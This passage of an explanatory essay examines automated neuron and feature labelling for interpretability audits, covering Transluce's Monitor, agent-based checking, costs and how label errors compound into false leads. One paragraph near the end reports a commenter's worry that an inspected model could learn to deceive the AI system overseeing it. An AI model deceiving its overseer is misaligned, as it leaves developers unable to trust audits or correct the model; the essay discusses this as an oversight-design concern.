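Its labels come from Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who released a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. According to *Oversight Assistants*, a language model scores candidate descriptions by how well each matches the neuron's real behaviour, and the researchers train a specialised model on the high-scoring ones. This model has only 8 billion parameters, so describing neurons with it takes little compute.

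Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* says that Transluce used Monitor to investigate several puzzling behaviours, including why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. The answer alone reveals little about the cause, but the active neurons might reveal more. If the display included a group of neurons labelled as calendar dates, the model might be treating the numbers as dates, which would explain the error because 11 September comes after 8 September. The user could test this by weakening the group and asking the question again.

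Automatic selection can discard useful evidence. In the same example, an AI system that removed every group without an obvious connection to arithmetic would remove the dates, which are the most useful clue.

The published evaluation mainly concerns the labels. Choi and colleagues report that their labels are similar in quality to a human expert's on automated measures, and Steinhardt rates them at or slightly above human quality. But the training favoured labels that scored well automatically, so a high automated score is weaker evidence of quality than a high score on an independent test. Huang and colleagues had found that higher scores didn't mean greater accuracy among OpenAI's best-scoring labels. The investigations of puzzling behaviour are more relevant to Monitor itself, but they don't measure how often Monitor leaves out a neuron that mattered.

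### AI agents as the main readers

Transluce's founders want teams of AI agents to map a model and report to people. The main attraction is cost. A language model could label and lightly check all 33.5 million features for about $65,000, assuming a plausible price of about 0.2 cents per feature. Many copies could work at once, which would avoid a 280-year wait.

Agents can also run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which treats each explanation of a feature as a hypothesis to test and revise. The agent also changes activations to check the feature's effects, and it keeps a record that people can inspect. The paper suggests using the method to recheck collections such as Neuronpedia's.

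Experiments cost far more than labels. If an agent wrote 25,000 tokens per feature, as many as in one AuditBench audit, covering the whole dictionary would cost about $4.2 million at $5 per million tokens, not counting the text the agent reads. A large company could afford that. But checking all 563 trillion pairs of features at a hundredth of a cent each would cost about $56 billion, so agents also need a way to decide what to look at.

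Agents also inherit errors from the labels and add their own. If 80% of labels are right and an agent interprets 90% of those correctly, only 72% of its conclusions combine a correct label with a correct interpretation. If an explanation depends on five of these conclusions and the errors are independent, all five will be sound only about 19% of the time.

Rare problems are even harder to find, and an agent that is accurate enough for a small dictionary can be nearly useless for a large one. Suppose 100 features in a dictionary of about 33.5 million concern a hidden problem, and an agent recognises 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless features. It would report 90 real leads and about 33,500 false ones. In a dictionary of a million features, the same error rate would produce only about 1,000 false leads.

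A second test with the same error rates would leave 81 real leads and only about 34 false ones, if its errors were independent of the first test's. Independence is difficult to achieve, because a second agent that reads the same label will probably make the same mistake. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the 2024 study, warns that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. According to the notes, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Two agents that saw only the feature's name could therefore both wrongly conclude that the model was representing the bridge.

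A better second test would use a different kind of evidence, such as new text or steering. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that gives auditors activation examples and interventions along with each feature's description. An agent still has to use this evidence well, and the agent in AuditBench gained little from its feature lists.

The model under inspection could also cause errors. A commenter on *Oversight Assistants* worries that a capable model might learn to deceive the AI system that oversees it. The commenter thinks this is less likely if developers use the overseer only for audits, not in training, because the model then learns less about how the overseer works.

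People can check a random sample of an agent's reports, but if they look only at flagged features, they will find false leads and miss the ten real ones that the agent overlooked. A random sample of the unflagged features would almost certainly miss those ten too. To estimate how often an agent overlooks something, developers would need planted problems like AuditBench's, but with features they already know.
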